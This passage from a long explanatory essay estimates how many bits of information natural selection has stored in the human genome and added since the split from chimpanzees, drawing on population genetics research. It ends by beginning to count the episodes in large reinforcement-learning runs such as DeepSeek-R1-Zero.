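Their program, FitCoal, works from a tally of how many variants appear once in the sample, how many appear twice, and so on, and looks for a population history that would produce that tally. But very different histories can produce almost the same tally. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) constructed a history with only a mild decline that matched the tally from the severe bottleneck almost exactly. They then simulated DNA under the mild history and tested three programs on it. Two recovered roughly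 the right history, but FitCoal inferred a severe crash, even though they had given it the exact expected tally, free of sampling noise.

They also pointed out that Hu and colleagues had found the crash in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should show up in the genomes of both groups. *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it.

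The fossil evidence is weaker on both sides. Chris Stringer, interviewed for the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, said he would have expected a severe global climate shift to leave more of a gap in the fossil record. Hu's team replied that the people living in Eurasia at the time may not have been ancestors of anyone alive today. Fossils from the period are too sparse to settle this, but the statistical objections are strong, and the crash probably didn't happen as described.

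The ceiling is nearly the same whether or not the proposed bottleneck happened. The bottleneck would have lasted about 4,700 generations, less than 2% of the total. At 600 bits per generation, those generations would contribute 2.8 million bits, and cutting Ne from 10,000 to 1,280 would reduce this to about 360,000. The ceiling of 1.5 × 10⁸ bits would therefore fall by less than 2%. A population crash could have done more damage to information already in the genome, because stronger drift lets mildly harmful variants spread.

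### Heritable differences in fitness

People vary greatly in how many children they have, but V excludes variation due to luck. A child who drowns at six leaves no descendants, however good their genes, so using the total variance in offspring number in the formula would count every such accident as information.

Researchers can separate genetic differences from luck by comparing relatives. If genes affect reproduction, close relatives should resemble each other in their number of offspring more than distant ones do. *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to 19 wild populations of birds and mammals, with records of 249,430 individuals over periods of 11 to 63 years. The researchers counted each animal's lifetime offspring, including zero for the many that died young. Their statistical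 model allowed for other reasons relatives might be alike, such as sharing a mother or a birth year.

The heritable variance in relative fitness had a median of 0.10 and a mean of 0.185, with estimates for single populations running from 0.003 to 0.497. On average it made up only about 3% of the total variance, so using the total would inflate the ceiling roughly thirtyfold. (The heritable figure leaves out the effects of particular gene combinations, which the bound includes, so for a ceiling it is slightly too low.)

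Other studies have found less heritable variance in fitness. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022), in *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, followed about 6,000 common terns and estimated a heritable variance of effectively zero, though with high uncertainty. McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues (2014), in *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, report a similar result for red squirrels. They note a theoretical reason to expect low values, which is that strong selection uses up the variation it acts on as the best variants spread to every individual.

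Even where the variance is high, much of it can't be going into new adaptation. A theorem of the geneticist R. A. Fisher implies that with a heritable variance of 0.10, selection alone would raise average fitness by 10% per generation. Fitness would double about every seven generations and the population would soon grow explosively, which none of the 19 populations did. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that harmful mutations, migration or a changing environment must have cancelled the gains. So a large part of V probably goes into repairing damage and catching up with new conditions.

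The best human evidence comes from old family records. *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland* (Lynch and Lynch, 2017) used an Icelandic genealogy covering more than two centuries and found that full siblings tended to have similar numbers of children, in every decade of birth. Parents pass on wealth and habits as well as genes, so this similarity overstates the effect of genes. *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* (Young, Chesterton and colleagues, 2023) traced the descendants of 2,230 people from two Swiss communities and found that the number of children a person had still affected their expected genetic contribution about ten generations later. The number of children a person has over a lifetime is therefore a sensible measure of fitness in humans too.

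We can roughly estimate V before modern medicine. Suppose half of all newborns died childless, and the standard deviation of family size among the rest was about 70% of the mean. The total variance in relative fitness would then be about 2. If 3% of this was heritable, as in the wild animals, V would be 0.06. This is close to the 0.042 implied by Hledík and colleagues' figure of 0.03 bits, but the 3% comes from other species.

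Values for living people would be a poor substitute. Where nearly all children survive and most couples use contraception, the genes that affect family size are unlikely to be those that mattered to a foraging ape in Africa. Conditions also varied in the past. A new disease or a change in climate could have raised V for a few hundred generations, and a long stable period could have lowered it.

### The ceiling

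With 250,000 generations and the 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues calculated, the ceiling is

600 × 250,000 = 1.5 × 10⁸ bits

The older limits of 0.1 to 1 bit per generation, which leave out population size, would give only 2.5 × 10⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁵ bits. The table shows how the larger figure changes when one input varies and the others stay at 250,000 generations, an Ne of 10,000 and a V of 0.042.

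| Input changed | New value | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | 190,000 to 400,000 | 1.1 × 10⁸ to 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| Ne, if it was 100,000 for the first five million years | 85,000 on average | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| V, median of the wild populations | 0.10 | 3.6 × 10⁸ |
| V, mean of the wild populations | 0.185 | 6.7 × 10⁸ |
| V, lowest and highest wild population | 0.003 to 0.497 | 1.1 × 10⁷ to 1.8 × 10⁹ |

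V changes the result most, by a factor of more than 150 between the populations with the lowest and highest values. But V's average over 250,000 generations is unlikely to lie at either extreme, and within its likelier range, Ne matters at least as much. The mutation rate also affects the result indirectly, because halving it doubles both the Ne inferred from diversity and the number of generations inferred from DNA differences. A ceiling that relied on DNA for both would therefore quadruple.

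Errors in Ne and V can also compound. An Ne of 85,000 with the median V of 0.10 gives about 3 × 10⁹ bits, half the storage capacity of the genome. The traditional Ne with a V of 0.003 gives about 10⁷ bits. The central figure of 1.5 × 10⁸ bits could therefore be more than ten times too high or too low, though it is more likely to be too low, given the evidence on ancient population sizes.

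## How much information the functional genome holds

The human genome can hold 6 × 10⁹ bits, at 2 bits per base pair. That is 40 times the most that selection could have added since the split from chimpanzees, which is 1.5 × 10⁸ bits. Most of this capacity is probably unused, because at most positions one nucleotide seems to do as well as another. How much information the genome actually holds depends on how many positions matter and how narrowly selection specifies each one.

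### Counting the positions that matter

Geneticists find these positions by comparing species. Mutations occur throughout the genome, so if a position has hardly changed over a very long time, selection has probably removed the mutations there. Such a position is called a constrained site. *The performance of genetic-constraint metrics varies significantly across the human noncoding genome* gives the example of a base that is identical in humans and fish, whose lineages have had hundreds of millions of years to diverge.

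*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) estimates the amount of functional DNA from places where one species has gained or lost a stretch of DNA relative to another. In DNA without a function, these insertions and deletions fall more or less at random, so the distances between neighbouring ones follow a predictable pattern. Real genomes have many more long uninterrupted stretches than this pattern predicts, and the excess shows how much DNA selection has protected. By this method, humans and horses share about 111 million protected bases, but humans and mice, whose DNA has diverged further, share only 69 million. Extrapolating back to no divergence gives an estimate of 8.2% of the human genome, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2% (220 to 286 million bases). The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional DNA has stayed constant, which may not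 be true.

The Zoonomia project compared the genomes of 240 placental mammal species base by base. In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) scored how conserved each human base is and compared the scores with those of ancestral repeats, old copies of mobile DNA that have mostly lost any function. From the difference, they estimated that at least 332 million bases, or 10.7% of the human genome, are constrained. Identifying which bases are constrained is harder than estimating the total, and they could identify only 101 million when allowing 5% false positives.

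Comparisons with distant relatives can't reveal sites that became important only in primates. Kuderna, Ulirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes*, found more than 267,000 binding sites for gene-regulating proteins that are constrained in primates but not in other placental mammals. Their total was still lower than Zoonomia's. At the same threshold, 3.1% of bases passed their test in primates, compared with 7.1% in mammals, though longer constrained stretches covered 5.1% of the genome. The figures are lower mostly because primates have been diverging for only about 65 million years, so many bases are unchanged just because no mutation has happened to spread there.

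The newest estimate avoids the problem by using differences among living people. Harmful variants tend to stay rare, so an excess of rare variants in a region suggests selection. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, estimated that about 9% of mutations in noncoding DNA (the DNA that doesn't specify proteins) are harmful, or 7.7% after correcting for a bias in the method. About four-fifths of these harmful mutations reduce fitness by less than 0.1%. Only 17% of the harmful mutations fall in the 5% of sites most conserved across primates.

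Methods with quite different weaknesses therefore give answers of roughly 8% to 11%.

### Why a constrained site holds less than 2 bits

A site holds the full 2 bits only if selection insists on a single nucleotide. Shadrin and Parkhomchuk (2014), in *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity*, use a standard formula for the general case:

information at a site = 2 − H

A site in the genome holds 2 − H bits of information, where H is the entropy, in bits, of the nucleotides found at that site once evolution has run long enough for all the acceptable ones to appear. If two nucleotides work equally well and the other two are fatal, H is 1 bit, so the site holds 1 bit.

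Some of this slack is built into the genetic code. Three bases could carry 6 bits, but they specify only one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal, which takes at most 4.4 bits, or about 1.5 per base. At some positions, any of the four bases gives the same amino acid. Christmas and colleagues identified 18.5% of these positions as constrained, compared with 74.1% of the positions where every change alters the protein. Regulatory DNA also has slack, because a protein can often bind to several similar sequences or to the same sequence a little further along.

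Many changes to proteins are harmless too. *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Graur, 2017) estimates that about 40% of mutations in protein-coding DNA are harmful. Each site can change in three ways, so on average 1.2 of the three are harmful. If every change is harmful at 40% of sites and none is harmful at the rest, those 40% hold 2 bits each and the rest hold none, for an average of 0.8 bits per site. If the harmful changes are spread as evenly as possible, the average is about 0.5 bits. Both figures assume that selection always removes harmful changes, so weak selection would lower them.

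The table converts the estimates to bits, using 0.5 bits per base as a low value and 2 bits as the maximum.

| Estimate | Bases | At 0.5 bits each | At 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas and colleagues, individually identified bases | 101 million | 5 × 10⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
| Kuderna and colleagues, constrained stretches | 157 million | 8 × 10⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁸ |
| Rands and colleagues | 254 million | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 5.1 × 10⁸ |
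| Christmas and colleagues, estimated total | 332 million | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁸ |

The low value fits the figure from Rands and colleagues because the protected stretches it counts include bases that can change freely. Individually constrained bases probably hold more information. The first two rows miss many constrained sites, so a reasonable range is 1.3 × 10⁸ to 6.6 × 10⁸ bits. One bit for each of the 254 million bases gives a working figure of 2.5 × 10⁸ bits (32 megabytes), about 4% of the genome's capacity.

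This leaves out sites where selection is too weak to detect. In the thousand-site simulation by Hledík and colleagues, each site held only 0.088 bits. If the other 2.8 billion or so bases in the human genome each held that much, they would add 2.5 × 10⁸ bits. Nobody has shown that they do, and it seems unlikely for the whole genome, but weakly selected sites could hold a large amount of undetected information.

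In 2012 ENCODE, a project that maps biochemical activity across the genome, gave a much larger figure for functional DNA, about 80% of the genome. It counted DNA as functional if at least one of its tests had detected activity there, such as a cell copying the DNA into RNA. At 2 bits per base, 80% of the genome would be about 5 × 10⁹ bits. But activity alone doesn't imply any information in the sense used here. If a cell copies a stretch of DNA whatever its sequence, and the sequence doesn't affect survival or reproduction, selection has added no information there. The dispute over the word "functional" therefore has little effect on the estimate in bits.

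### The argument from harmful mutations

Haldane and, later, the chemist Manfred Eigen concluded that the need to remove harmful mutations limits a genome to about 1/μ functional sites, where μ is the mutation rate per site. At a rate of 10⁻⁸ per generation, the limit would be 100 million sites.

Yudkowsky turned this into a limit in bytes in his 2007 post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. A mutation that kills its first carrier causes one death. A mutation that adds only a 0.01% risk of death also causes one death, because it spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it kills one of them. Every base that matters therefore needs the same amount of selection to protect it, however small its effect. Yudkowsky reasoned that mammals get about 1 bit of selection per generation and can protect no more than 100 million bases, so the design of a human being has to fit into 25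 megabytes, at 2 bits per base.

The argument for that limit doesn't work, and the limit is close to the 32 megabytes estimated above only by coincidence. Yudkowsky tested the argument with a simulation in which each pair had four children and the fitter half of the population survived. The simulated genomes held more information than the limit allowed. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information grew with 1/μ² instead of 1/μ. Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to cite the calculation, though he still believed that most of the genome was junk.

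The wiki of LessWrong, the forum that hosts the post, explains the mistake. Each mutation may lead to one death, but one death can remove many mutations, because the individuals who die tend to carry more of them than average. If individuals carry M harmful mutations on average, the standard deviation is about √M, and the fitter half carries about 0.8√M fewer than average. This is the mechanism behind MacKay's fast rate of gain. The population reaches a balance when selection removes mutations as fast as new ones arrive. If all 3 billion sites mattered, each copy of the genome would pick up 30 new mutations per generation, and the population would reach this balance at about 1,400 mutations per copy, leaving more than 99.9999% of sites intact. Real selection is much less precise, so the example refutes the 1/μ limit but isn't a realistic estimate of what the genome can hold.

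The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in the comments. He imagined a program in which most of the code arises at random or by copying, and a programmer chooses only K bits. Far more than K bits of the finished program could still do something useful. Likewise, a copied gene can gain a new function after a few changes. Yudkowsky correctly replied that every useful base still needs protection from mutation, however it got there. This means that a limit on how fast selection adds information tells us little about how many bases are functional. But it also means that the 25-megabyte bound depended entirely on the calculation that the simulations had contradicted.

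Graur revived the argument ten years later, using birth rates. Suppose the genome has n functional sites, harmful mutations arise at a rate u per site, and the effects of the mutations multiply. Average fitness is then (1 − 2u)ⁿ of what it would be without mutations, so the average person must have about e^(2un) children to keep the population constant. Graur takes 2 children per person, or 4 per couple, as the most that human populations could have sustained. With the lowest plausible value of u, a genome that is 10% functional requires 1.6 children per person. A genome that is 80% functional requires 51, or 102 per couple, and all but two of those 102 would die or fail to reproduce.

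The resulting upper limit on the functional share of the genome differs between versions of the paper. It is 15% in one full text and 25% in the abstract listed by PubMed, where the true share is described as probably much lower. The University of Houston's *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported* gives 25% as the limit and 10% to 15% as the likely range. *The Case for Junk DNA* gives about 10%, using a related method that compares the 70 to 150 new mutations each person has with the 2.1 to 10 harmful ones that humans are thought to tolerate.

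Graur's calculation has a more serious problem than the disagreement between versions. The lowest value of u assumes that only 4% of mutations in functional DNA are harmful, a tenth of Graur's best estimate. With that best estimate, even a genome that is 5% functional would require at least 24 children per couple. Graur acknowledges that if more than 20% of mutations in functional DNA were harmful, the limit on the functional share of the genome would fall below 2%, which is clearly too low. Graur concludes that the harmful share must be very small, but a flaw in the formula is a more natural explanation.

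Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, identify what that is. The formula compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations at all, and no such person has ever lived. If 5% of the genome is functional and each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1%, the chance of being born without any is about e⁻³²⁰. A person's actual competitors carry hundreds of harmful mutations too. Under these assumptions, the logarithm of fitness follows a bell curve with a variance of nus, where s is the harm done by each mutation. The fittest of a billion people would be about five standard deviations above the average, with a fitness of

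e^(5√(nus))

times the average. For the 5% genome this is 1.56, compared with 4.95 for the imaginary person without mutations. Even if the whole genome were functional, the fittest person would need only 1.88 times the average number of children if each mutation did 0.1% harm, though 7.39 times if each did 1%.

The reply assumes that people with harmful mutations lose out to others, so that the total number of survivors stays the same. If the mutations killed embryos regardless of competition, parents would still have to make up the losses with extra births. But most of the harmful mutations that Di and colleagues found have small effects, which makes the reply more convincing than Graur's limit. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues claim only that harmful mutations don't rule out a high functional share. They don't argue that most of the genome is functional, and they think much of the criticism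 of ENCODE's 80% is justified.

Their formula also gives the share of fitness variance that goes into maintenance. With 8.2% of the genome functional and each mutation reducing fitness by 1%, nus is 0.013, about a third of the 0.042 variance on which the ceiling of 600 bits per generation is based. The share is smaller if the typical mutation does less harm.

### Maintaining information with weak selection

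Hledík and colleagues calculate how much information a population can maintain for a given cost of selection C. In the simplest case, a site has two variants and selection removes every harmful mutation as soon as it appears. In a population of N, a mutation appears at the site with probability Nμ per generation, and removing it at once adds about 1/(N ln 2) to the cost of selection. Maintaining 1 bit at the site therefore has an average cost of μ/ln 2, so a population can maintain C ln 2/μ bits. With a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ and the cost of 0.03 used for the 600-bit ceiling, that is about 2 million bits, far less than the human genome seems to hold.

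Weak selection is much more efficient. Most of the time the whole population has the same variant at a site, so there are no fitness differences and no cost. Selection needs only to make the better variant somewhat more likely to be the one that drift has fixed. When its strength s is small and mutations are rare, the site holds about N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits at a cost of Nμs²/(2 ln 2). The strength cancels out, leaving

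information maintained per unit of cost ≈ N/μ

For an effective population of 10,000, this is 10¹² bits per unit of cost, so a cost of 0.03 could maintain 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, five times the genome's capacity. In the thousand-site simulation, weak selection maintained about 71,000 bits per unit of cost, about 50 times what immediate removal would have maintained at the same mutation rate.

According to Hledík and colleagues, the computer scientist Chris Watkins had already found in 2008 that when mutations are common relative to population size, weak selection can maintain 1/(4μ²) bits per unit of cost. This is the same inverse-square relationship as in Dai's simulation. Watkins also showed that without recombination, a population can maintain only about ln(N)/μ bits whatever the cost, so the old limit of Haldane and Eigen is still roughly right for asexual organisms.

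We can't tell from these results how much information the human genome holds. Sites interfere with one another when selection is strong, neighbouring sites tend to be inherited together, and some variants help only in certain combinations. Hledík and colleagues regard the general limit on maintained information as an open problem. Shadrin and Parkhomchuk propose that all species operate close to a maximum set by their mutation rate, but their model leaves out recombination, so it may not apply to humans. The estimate from constrained sites is therefore a better guide than any current theoretical limit.

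### How old the information is

Nearly all of this information is far older than the human lineage. Rands and colleagues estimate that half of today's constrained noncoding DNA has gained or lost its constraint in about the last 130 million years. For protein-coding DNA, the same turnover takes about 1.3 billion years, longer than animals have existed. Kuderna and colleagues found that 99% of the protein-coding segments constrained in primates are also constrained in other mammals and vertebrates.

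At the rates Rands and colleagues give, only about 3% of constrained noncoding DNA and 0.3% of constrained coding DNA would turn over in the six million years since the split from chimpanzees. These figures don't measure what selection wrote in that time, because an old sequence can become important when something elsewhere in the genome changes, even if its own letters stay the same.

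## How much the human lineage has added since its split from chimpanzees

The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, but selection favoured only a small fraction of the changes behind those differences. Most of the others spread by drift and had little or no effect on survival. To estimate how much information selection added, we must count the changes in the human lineage, work out how many selection drove, and convert that number to bits.

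### Changes on the human branch

The 35 million differences cover 1.23% of the genome, according to *What makes us human*. Some are variants that only some members of one species carry, and leaving those out lowers the figure to about 1%, or 28 million. Chimpanzees have been evolving for as long as humans have, so about half of these changes, or 14 million, happened on the human branch. This matches the rate of 0.00473 changes per site since the split. If chimpanzees and gorillas share a letter and humans have a different one, the change probably happened in humans.

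*Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes that most of these changes are in noncoding DNA. Only about 30,000 changes, spread across nearly 18,000 genes, altered an amino acid in a protein. Very few of those are recent. *A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins* lists 42 amino-acid changes that all living people share and that Neanderthals and their relatives lacked. Even if selection drove every one, they would hold at most 84 bits.

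Insertions, deletions and duplications affect far more DNA than single-letter changes do. Insertions and deletions make up about 90 million bases of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and Yoo and colleagues found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome can't be matched one-to-one with the genomes of other apes. But the number of bases is a poor measure of information. A duplication that copies 10,000 bases adds 20,000 bits of storage capacity, yet selection only affected whether the copy spread. *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression* gives human chromosome 2, which formed when two ancestral chromosomes fused, as an example of a change covering an entire chromosome, but the fusion was a single event. Single-letter changes outnumber these larger events several times over, so the estimate below counts only single-letter changes,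 which makes it slightly too low.

### Separating selection from drift

Geneticists estimate selection's share with the McDonald–Kreitman test, which compares the differences between species with the variation within one. Some mutations in a gene change an amino acid. Others, called synonymous mutations, leave the protein unchanged and spread almost entirely by drift. If all amino-acid mutations were either neutral or so harmful that selection removed them at once, the ratio of amino-acid to synonymous changes would be the same between species as within one. Helpful mutations raise the ratio between species because they spread too fast to be seen often as variants within a species but end up as fixed differences between species.

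The human branch has about 38,000 synonymous changes in the same genes. Suppose that living people carry 68 amino-acid variants for every 100 synonymous ones. Drift should then have fixed about 26,000 amino-acid changes. The actual number is 30,000, so selection would account for the extra 4,000, or 13%. The general formula for this share is

α = 1 − (D_S · P_N) / (D_N · P_S)

where D is the number of fixed differences, P is the number of variants within the species, N stands for amino-acid changes and S for synonymous ones.

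The formula fails when applied directly to human data. *Greater strength of selection and higher proportion of beneficial amino acid changing mutations* (Zhen, Huber and colleagues, 2020) reports a share of −41% for humans and chimpanzees, but a share can't be negative. The main reason is that mildly harmful variants can persist for a long time without ever reaching fixation, which inflates P_N. Leaving out variants with a frequency below 20% raised the result to −1%. Mildly helpful variants also persist and cause a similar error. *An efficient and robust ABC approach to infer the rate and strength of adaptation* (Murga-Moreno, Casillas and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated population in which most of the helpful mutations had weak effects. A widely used version of the test gave 20% for this population, when the true share was 37%.

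Zhen and colleagues therefore modelled how many mildly harmful changes drift should have fixed, which depends on population size. In their simpler model, chimpanzees and the common ancestors had the same small population as early humans, about 7,000, and α was 6.2% on the human branch. With 30,000 chimpanzees and 60,000 common ancestors, α was 16.0%, because larger populations fix fewer harmful changes, so more of the observed changes are attributed to positive selection. The second model is more believable because it gives similar values for the differences between humans and chimpanzees (25%) and between humans and macaques (26%), whereas the simpler model gives 11% and −8%.

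Zhen and colleagues also cite an estimate of 13.5% for the human branch, with a range of roughly 10% to 17%, from a method that allows for weakly helpful variants. Murga-Moreno and colleagues got similar values with a faster version of the method. A reasonable range for α is therefore 6% to 17%, and the true value is probably in the upper half.

An excess of amino-acid changes can also arise without selection. When chromosomes exchange DNA, the repair process slightly favours G and C over A and T, so a change to G or C can spread without helping its carriers. *Hotspots of Biased Nucleotide Substitutions in Human Genes* identifies the 20 genes, from a set of 3,878, with the strongest excess of amino-acid changes on the human lineage. In the fastest-changing parts of those genes, unusually many changes were from A or T to G or C. Some famous examples of human adaptation may therefore be results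 of this bias instead. Its effect on the overall share seems small, though. When Zhen and colleagues used only changes that the bias can't affect, α for humans and chimpanzees went from 25% to 26%.

Much of this adaptation had little to do with what makes humans unusual. Enard, Cai and colleagues estimate in *Viruses are a dominant driver of protein adaptation in mammals* (2016) that viruses drove close to 30% of the adaptive amino-acid changes in proteins that humans share with other mammals. For proteins that interact with viruses, Murga-Moreno and colleagues put α, the share of amino-acid substitutions that were adaptive, at 24.8%, with a range of 16.5% to 41.4%.

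### Regulatory changes

Protein-coding DNA makes up only about 1% of the genome, and functional noncoding DNA about 7%. Much of this noncoding DNA is regulatory, meaning it controls when and where genes are active. *Complex genetic architecture underlies human hand and foot evolution* counts 2,461,335 fixed changes on the human branch that might matter, all in DNA accessible to regulatory proteins in the developing skeleton of the hands and feet. But the same method gives 2,012,269 on the chimpanzee branch, and many of the changes on both branches are probably neutral.

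Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that hardly changed during most of vertebrate evolution but changed a lot in humans. Geneticists have found about 2,700, most of them noncoding, and at least 250 seem to control gene activity in the developing brain. Because selection had protected these regions for hundreds of millions of years, a burst of changes in one probably has a specific cause. That cause could be adaptation, but a region can also change quickly because it has lost its function or because DNA repair favors G and C.

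No study seems to give a value of α for regulatory DNA as a whole. The simplest assumption is that adaptive changes are as common per functional base in regulatory DNA as in proteins. Multiplying the 4,000 adaptive protein changes by seven then gives 28,000 regulatory ones, for a total of 32,000. The accelerated regions could supply 8,100 of the regulatory changes if each region had three selected changes. The regulatory figure is still the weakest part of the estimate.

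### Two ways of converting changes to bits

At the maximum of 2 bits per site, 32,000 selected changes hold 64,000 bits. The estimate of 2.5 × 10⁸ bits for the functional genome uses the same scale.

The other method starts from a single new mutation. In a population with N copies of each gene, drift alone gives it a 1/N chance of fixation. If selection raises that chance to ψ, the information gained, according to Hledík and colleagues, is

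D = ψ log₂(Nψ) + (1 − ψ) log₂[N(1 − ψ)/(N − 1)]

An effective population of 10,000 people has 20,000 copies of each gene. A mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of fixation, 400 times its chance under drift, so it gains

0.02 × log₂ 400 + 0.98 × log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.144 bits

Only one in 50 such mutations reaches fixation, so this comes to about 7 bits per fixed mutation. A mutation with an advantage of only 0.05% is 20 times as likely to reach fixation as it would be under drift alone, which gives about 3 bits. In the estimate that put α at 13.5%, weakly helpful mutations made up about 70% of the adaptive changes, so the average is probably below 7 bits.

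The two methods give different figures because they allow drift different amounts of time. The 2-bit figure compares the site with what mutation and drift would produce if they ran forever, with each nucleotide there a quarter of the time. In the six million years since the split, drift would have changed only about one site in 200, and produced any particular new nucleotide at about one in 600. The favoured nucleotide is therefore much less likely to have appeared by chance in that time, so the other method gives more bits. The difference shrinks as time passes, because drift has more chances to produce the same nucleotide.

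The 7-bit figure should therefore be compared with the ceiling of 1.5 × 10⁸ bits, since both measure change relative to drift since the split. The inherited stock is the right comparison for the 2-bit figure.

### The total

The low estimate counts only protein changes and uses the 6.2% share. The central estimate uses 13.5% and adds the 28,000 regulatory changes. The high estimate assumes that functional noncoding DNA changes as fast as the rest of the genome and that selection drives 16% of those changes, the same share as in proteins. The assumed rate of change is generous, because selection prevents many changes at functional sites.

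| Estimate | Selected changes | At 2 bits each | At 7 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,900 | 4,000 | 13,000 |
| Central | 32,000 | 64,000 | 220,000 |
| High | 160,000 | 320,000 | 1.1 million |

About 100,000 bits is a reasonable estimate, but the true value could easily be several times higher or lower. If selection had driven all 14 million changes on the human branch, they would still hold only 28 million bits at 2 bits each. The central estimate adds less than 1/3,000 to the inherited stock, and even at 7 bits per change it is only about 1/700 of the ceiling.

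If 32,000 changes were selected over 250,000 generations, that is about one every 8 generations. Haldane's limit of about one every 300 generations would allow only about 830, and even the low estimate is more than twice that. Measured in bits, though, the central estimate is 0.3 to 0.9 per generation, close to Kimura's 0.29 and to Worden's limits. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Kimura reached his rate with far fewer changes and many more bits per change.

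One informal online estimate puts the difference between the human and chimpanzee programs for brain development at about 25,000 bits. It starts with the 250 accelerated regions that seem to be active in the developing brain, and allows about 30 bits to locate each change among 3 billion bases. The total implies roughly 830 changes, or about three per region.

Mutation produced each change at some site, and selection made it more likely to spread, so selection never had to pick a location out of 3 billion. The 30 bits per change would make sense for a list of edits that turned one genome into the other, though even that list would need about 8 fewer bits per change because its order doesn't matter. At 2 bits each, the 830 changes hold about 1,700 bits, and at 7 bits each, about 5,800.

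The estimate also assumes that selection drove every change in these regions and that no changes elsewhere affected the brain. The second assumption is very doubtful, because brain traits depend on huge numbers of variants with small effects. The final figure of 25,000 bits isn't absurd, since it is between a ninth and two-fifths of the central total for the whole genome. But if it is about right, that's because the estimate counts too few changes and too many bits for each, and these errors roughly cancel.

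### Recent selection on many genes at once

A count of fixed differences leaves out variants that selection has made more common without fixing them. Ancient DNA shows these shifts directly. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, spanning 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. For each of 9.7 million variants, they tested whether its frequency had moved steadily in one direction, beyond what ancestry and drift could explain.

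They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%, with a median selection coefficient of 0.86%. Using a looser threshold, at which about half of the results should be false, they found 7,689 places outside a dense cluster of immune genes, which implies more than 3,800 real cases. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, studied 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found only 31 significant signals. The two studies used different methods and very different samples, so the smaller number doesn't disprove the larger one, but nobody has yet found selection on thousands of genes outside West Eurasia.

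Some of this selection acted on many variants at once. The variants that predict schizophrenia today became less common as a group, and the trend disappeared only after Akbari and colleagues removed 825 places in the genome. Migration can be mistaken for this kind of selection because it also changes the frequencies of many variants together. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europeans to differences in ancestry, not to selection. In Akbari and colleagues' data, a very strong trend in the variants for height vanished once they corrected for ancestry. The schizophrenia trend survived the same correction, but what those variants did for people 5,000 years ago is unknown.

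Thousands of cases of selection sound like a lot of information, but each shift is small. If selection raises a variant from 10% to 20% of the population, a genome drawn from that population gains

0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.064 bits

At that rate, 3,800 shifts come to about 240 bits. Over 10,000 years, or 400 generations, that is 0.6 bits per generation, which is within the range for the lineage as a whole.

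That match doesn't show that the rate was constant. Akbari and colleagues point out that if selection had been this widespread and steady for tens of thousands of years, populations around the world should have many fixed differences, but they have only a handful. Farming and crowded settlements may have made recent selection unusually intense. Selection also changes direction. One variant of the immune gene TYK2, which makes people with two copies highly vulnerable to tuberculosis, rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3%. If it disappears, a count of fixed differences will miss it. Directional selection accounts for only about 2% of the frequency changes in Akbari and colleagues' data, so even a large sample can miss many such episodes.

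Small shifts could still add up over the whole lineage. If a million sites each gained 0.088 bits, as in the thousand-site simulation, they would add 88,000 bits, nearly doubling the round figure of 100,000. No current method could detect selection that weak at individual sites.

The count also leaves out sites that became important without changing. At the turnover rate that Rands and colleagues estimated, selection would have begun protecting about 7 million noncoding bases since the split and stopped protecting roughly as many. At 1 bit each, the newly protected bases hold 7 million bits, far more than all the selected changes in the high estimate. Selection added very little of that information, because most of these bases already had the right nucleotide and drift would have changed only about one in 200 of them in six million years. Measured against drift over that period, protecting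 them adds at most 0.007 bits per base, or about 50,000 bits in all.

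## How many episodes a large reinforcement-learning run contains

The most information that rewards could supply in a training run depends on how many episodes the run contains. That number is the product of three settings:

episodes = steps × tasks per step × attempts per task

A step is usually one update of the weights, based on several attempts at each task in a batch. Published runs range from a few thousand episodes to about five million. The leading companies' runs are probably much larger, but these companies rarely publish their settings, so we have to infer the number of episodes from the computing power they use.

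### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings as 10,400 steps, 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question:

10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 episodes

Over the run, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training went through the set of questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions and an average of 26 attempts at each.

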